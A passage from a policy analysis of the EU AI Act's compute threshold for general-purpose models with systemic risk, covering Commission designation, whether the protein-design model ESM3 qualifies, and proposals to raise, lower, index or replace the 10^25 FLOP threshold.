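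Under that interpretation, a harm that an old model can cause just as easily as a new one isn't systemic, however serious it is. Many fake nudes would fall outside the definition. It is also unclear whether the Commission can designate a mediocre model with an enormous number of users. The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) seem to allow this, but the definition of systemic risk seems to rule it out.

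The comparison with the most advanced models also weakens one of the main defences of the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on designation to catch smaller models that are dangerous even though more advanced ones now exist. But if such a model can only do what the best models did two years ago, its capabilities are no longer equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission would have to base the designation on the model's impact, or on a particular ability in which it still matches the most advanced models.

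The Digital Services Act, which sets the 45-million-user rule for online platforms, covers part of the gap. It also covers search engines, and it applies regardless of how advanced their technology is. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine. That decision applies to the ChatGPT service and doesn't designate any model under the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. When a large platform uses a general-purpose model, the AI Act's preamble presumes that the platform's existing risk work is enough, unless significant risks emerge that this work doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this presumption makes sense only if the platform examines how its reach and the model's errors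 amplify each other.

### Could the Commission designate ESM3?

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) considers ESM3, a protein-design model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user provides part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. This can help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, but Qureshi and colleagues fear that it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which includes safety filtering.

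Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps can combine into a large one. If a hypothetical attacker had a 50% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, the chance of completing all seven would be about 0.8%. Raising four of those chances to 70% would increase the total to about 3%, almost four times as much. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and did not test them experimentally. They also cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk.

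Even if the danger is real, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 may not be one. The Act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Its preamble suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data without human labelling. ESM3 meets that description and can predict structures, generate sequences and identify functions. But these tasks all belong to protein biology, and the Act doesn't say whether variety within one field is enough.

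The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 falls outside the rules for general-purpose AI models. Their language criterion is based on the view that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they give models of physical systems as an example of what the rules don't cover. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 currently escapes meaningful regulation under the Act.

The compute figures make their case harder. They report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, ten times the guidelines' criterion for a general-purpose model. With their own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, however, the standard formula gives

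6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about one-fifteenth of the criterion. The same formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version, so the reported total is probably for that version, which may have been trained for more than two passes through the data. The downloadable version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, therefore seems to fail both the compute and language parts of the test. However, both parts are only indicative.

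Annex XIII helps them somewhat by naming biological sequences as a relevant type of input or output. It also refers to the state of the art for each type, so the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models instead of with chatbots. But this mention doesn't show that a model limited to biological sequences is general-purpose, because lawmakers may have been thinking of a broader model that can also process them. The Act also exempts models developed and released solely for scientific research. EvolutionaryScale licenses some versions of ESM3 commercially, so the exemption probably doesn't cover the whole family, but the company could invoke it for a version meant for academics.

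Qureshi and colleagues call designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. I think the new guidelines should come first. Without them, the Commission would have to argue against its own published interpretation of "general-purpose", and EvolutionaryScale would have a good argument in court. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by letting the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose, but they would have to amend the Act. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls. None of these measures would recall the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

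### Has the Commission used this power?

Designation does not appear to have made up for what compute misses. The Commission's main pages on the Act name no designated model. Its page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions a special meeting in October about loss of control over models but no qualified alert.

Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's page for Article 52 had no link to such a list in late October 2026, and the Commission doesn't seem to have published one elsewhere. The list must include models that qualify through their training compute as well as those the Commission designates, so a lack of designations can't explain why it is missing. Carey cites an estimate of about 25 models above the compute threshold in 2025.

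When a company modifies a model whose training compute it can't estimate, its limit under the one-third rule depends on whether the original model has systemic risk. The company has no official list where it can check this.

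## Should the threshold be raised, lowered or replaced?

A fixed number of FLOP changes its meaning as training runs grow and training methods improve. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest runs keep growing at that rate, they will be 64 to 125 times larger after three years (4^3 to 5^3). Suppose also that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a rate within the very wide range of current estimates. A capability that once took 10^25 FLOP will then, after three years, take

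10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

Over time, people who want the threshold to identify frontier models will therefore want to raise it, while those who want it to catch models with a particular dangerous capability will want to lower it.

The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, which calls for a rising threshold. But it also defines systemic risk by effects on society, and a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues point out, however, that an ability can become less dangerous as defences improve, sometimes with help from newer AI models. So even a threshold aimed at harm need not fall as fast as the compute needed to reach a given ability.

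### How many models does each threshold catch?

Epoch AI publicly lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it could not confidently rule out another 22. The newest model on the list is from mid-2025, so the total must be higher by now. Of the 25 listed models with a compute figure, all but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 would fall below a threshold of 10^26. The eight without a figure, which include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could be on either side.

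Outsiders can estimate training compute only roughly. In its wider database, Epoch AI considers even its "confident" figures accurate only to within a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. Its list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about one-sixtieth of the estimate that Mertens and colleagues used. If the threshold rose to 10^26, GPT-4.5 would leave the upper tier by Epoch AI's estimate, but by the other estimate it would be at about 40 times the new threshold.

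Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how quickly the number of such models will grow. Its three scenarios differ in how much companies invest, how many notable models they release and how many of those come close to the largest training run in compute.

| Notable models | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
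| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Released in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

The last row is an assumption in Epoch AI's projection, and the other rows are results. In the totals, Epoch AI leaves out models it does not consider notable and counts a base model and its later versions as one. A regulator that counted each version separately would have more models to oversee.

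### Raising the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks, and that a higher one would let the regulator concentrate on frontier models. The current threshold is also hard to plan for, because their estimates of how many models would exceed it ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

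Microsoft wants the threshold raised to the same number. Its German subsidiary sent a paper to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. The paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, calls the current threshold "too blunt" because it covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. Microsoft hoped the Commission would raise it before the duties began to apply in August 2025.

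There is a good historical argument for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. When negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the threshold. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of today is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would restore the original ratio.

If the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold makes up for only 17 to 20 months of growth, and most of that time has passed since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI's median projection is that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to catch. Their proposed threshold suited the middle of 2025, but if the Commission adopted it now, it would soon have to raise the threshold again.

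Raising the threshold would also exempt models more capable than those the lawmakers had in mind. Because training has become more efficient, a model trained today with 9 × 10^25 FLOP should be much more capable than the original GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25. The newer model's provider would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Epoch AI's list suggests that France's Mistral would benefit. It is the only EU developer on the list, and its two models, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would both fall below a threshold of 10^26. No German company is on the list. The burden on local companies is a legitimate concern for industrial policy, but it has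 no bearing on whether the models are dangerous.

### Keeping or lowering it

No government or company appears to have publicly asked for a lower threshold. Erben and colleagues give the main reason to lower it, that dangerous capabilities take less compute to reproduce over time, but they would lower the threshold only as a last resort. A lower threshold would also cover many older models unless the law excluded those developed before a certain date.

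Lowering the threshold to track a fixed capability would also soon erase the difference between the Act's two tiers. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^23 in a little over four years, and 10^23 is the Commission's indicative criterion for counting as a general-purpose model. Epoch AI had already found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 by May 2025.

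Keeping the threshold at 10^25 is easier to defend. A fixed threshold already exempts more capable models each year. At the same threefold rate, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP three years from now would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP today. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt models trained with up to ten times as much compute. People who worry more about what a model can do than about how it ranks among other models therefore have a reason to keep the current threshold, even if they don't want to lower it.

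The drawback is that the upper tier keeps growing. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold that catches too many models could burden smaller developers and research institutions and keep some models off the European market. If dozens of providers just above the threshold contested the presumption, the procedure for correcting wrong classifications would take up much of the AI Office's time.

According to Bertuzzi, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported both a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted a quicker or easier one. Such a change would make the 10^25 threshold more tolerable for companies whose models are far from the frontier.

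### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A relative threshold would avoid repeated arguments about the number. Erben and colleagues describe one that is always a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the fixed threshold they recommend. Of the 25 models with compute figures on Epoch AI's list, four would be above it and two exactly on it.

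A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of models manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, companies release only 11 notable models in 2030 that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, while the cumulative total above 10^26 FLOP reaches 235. Part of the difference arises because the 11 models are from a single year. A relative threshold would keep the systemic-risk category small only if older models left it as the threshold rose.

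A provider's systemic-risk duties for a model could then end because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the provider's model was as capable as before and perhaps had more users. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but makes much less sense if the aim is to prevent harm.

A relative threshold also depends heavily on the largest model's training compute, which companies often keep secret. If GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, the threshold would be 4 × 10^26, eight times higher than the Grok 4 figure implies. Erben and colleagues worry that leading companies could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They suggest using the trend across several frontier models, which no single company could shift as easily. The Commission receives confidential compute figures from providers, but if it set the threshold at a tenth of the largest figure, publishing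 the threshold would reveal that figure.

Erben and colleagues prefer a fixed threshold with reviews twice a year. At each review, the regulator would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. It would also have to allow for future growth in compute, because the compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles every six months. If models above the threshold kept showing little risk in evaluations, the regulator would have a reason to raise it.

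Regular reviews have drawbacks because companies could time their training runs and disclosures around the review dates, and the threshold could change partway through a training run, which takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that the regulator publish a non-binding forecast of how the threshold will change. They also lean towards a permanent expert body that follows developments between reviews, which would need more staff than an occasional committee.

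### Using a capability test instead

Microsoft considers capability evaluations the best measure and would rely on them more as they improve. Because current benchmarks go out of date quickly, it accepts compute for now and asks for a capability test as an "optional alternative".

An optional test can only make the upper tier smaller, because providers who can choose between two tests will choose the one that exempts their model. It would help the provider of a large but mediocre model, but it would not bring a small model with dangerous abilities into the tier. Missing such small models is the more serious failure of a compute threshold.

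The details of a benchmark test can affect which modified models need a new safety assessment. A draft of the Code of Practice would have exempted some modified models if, among other conditions, they scored no higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general capability. Microsoft wanted to require this for only a majority of relevant benchmark categories, and it suggested six, including reasoning, software engineering and autonomy. A model could then pass the test despite improving at software engineering and autonomy, which are especially relevant to cyberattacks and loss of control, if it had not improved in the other four categories. Such a model might still have needed a new assessment under the draft's other conditions, such as the requirement that no new systemic risks were expected.

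Microsoft also points out that, under any sharp compute limit, a provider just below the limit might skip a small round of safety training to avoid crossing it. Raising the threshold would only move this incentive to larger models. A capability test would remove it for training that makes a model safer without making it more capable.

A capability test would not require a new law, because Article 51(1)(a) already contains one and the Commission can add benchmarks to it. If the Commission specified a test that applied to every general-purpose model, not only at a provider's request, it could identify models with systemic risk both above and below the compute threshold. But the test would work only after training, so the Commission would still need to use training compute for early warning.

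### Looking at the developer's size or spending

The threshold could also be based on the company, for example on its revenue, instead of on the model. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and nobody would have to decide how to count synthetic data or which version of a model is new. This could also spare small companies more directly than a compute threshold does.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law therefore still depends on a compute threshold that can become outdated.

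Revenue alone is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with rich investors can train a very large model before it earns anything, and a large retailer can have enormous revenue and only a weak chatbot. A threshold based on AI spending would address the start-up problem, but Microsoft considers investment "even further removed" from capability than compute or data. Microsoft has an interest in this view because it would exceed any plausible threshold for size or spending, but the point is sound, since two companies can spend the same amount and end up with very different models.

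The EU would also have to amend the Act to adopt a trigger of this kind, because the Act classifies models, not companies. The Commission's power to change the compute threshold does not cover such a change.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff for the current threshold?

Erben and colleagues give the regulator's limited capacity as one of the main reasons to raise the threshold, because thorough evaluations take expertise and time. The AI Office has too few evaluation staff to examine every model in depth. Stan reported 36 in July 2026, about one for each model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, not counting the 22 uncertain cases or any models released since.

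The AI Office's limited staff is a weak reason to raise the threshold, which would release some providers from the duty to look for risks. The Act makes providers evaluate their own models, so staffing limits only how many of those models the Office can check, and it can choose which ones. The EU could also hire more people. In November 2026, three civil society groups and a number of researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

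But some of the AI Office's work does grow with every model in the upper tier, since it has to process notifications and contested classifications whether or not it considers the model important. A two-step rule could reduce this work. Providers would notify the Commission at 10^25 FLOP but take on the full duties only at 10^26, so the AI Office would still know who was training large models. Lawmakers would have to amend the Act, because the same condition currently triggers both notification and the other duties.

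### What has the Commission done so far?

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a capability requires, which could support a lower threshold, while better hardware makes larger training runs affordable, which could support a higher one. Although the Commission must act when a change is necessary, it also makes the first judgement about whether one is.

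To change the threshold under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either of them can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three, but neither can rewrite it. If the scrutiny takes the full six months, the compute used in the largest training runs may have doubled before the new threshold applies. Twice-yearly reviews would fit badly with this timetable, because the next review could begin before the result of the last one had taken effect.

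In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would use the AI Board meeting on 18 September to brief member states on its plans to update the threshold. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. If these are the criteria for designation, the order is unfortunate, because a higher threshold would leave more models that could be covered only through designation.

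Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that simplified other parts of the Act, left Article 51 unchanged. The AI Board met again on 18 November, and Uuk's account of the meeting covers topics including industrial AI, regulatory sandboxes and market surveillance, but not the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act by early December 2026.
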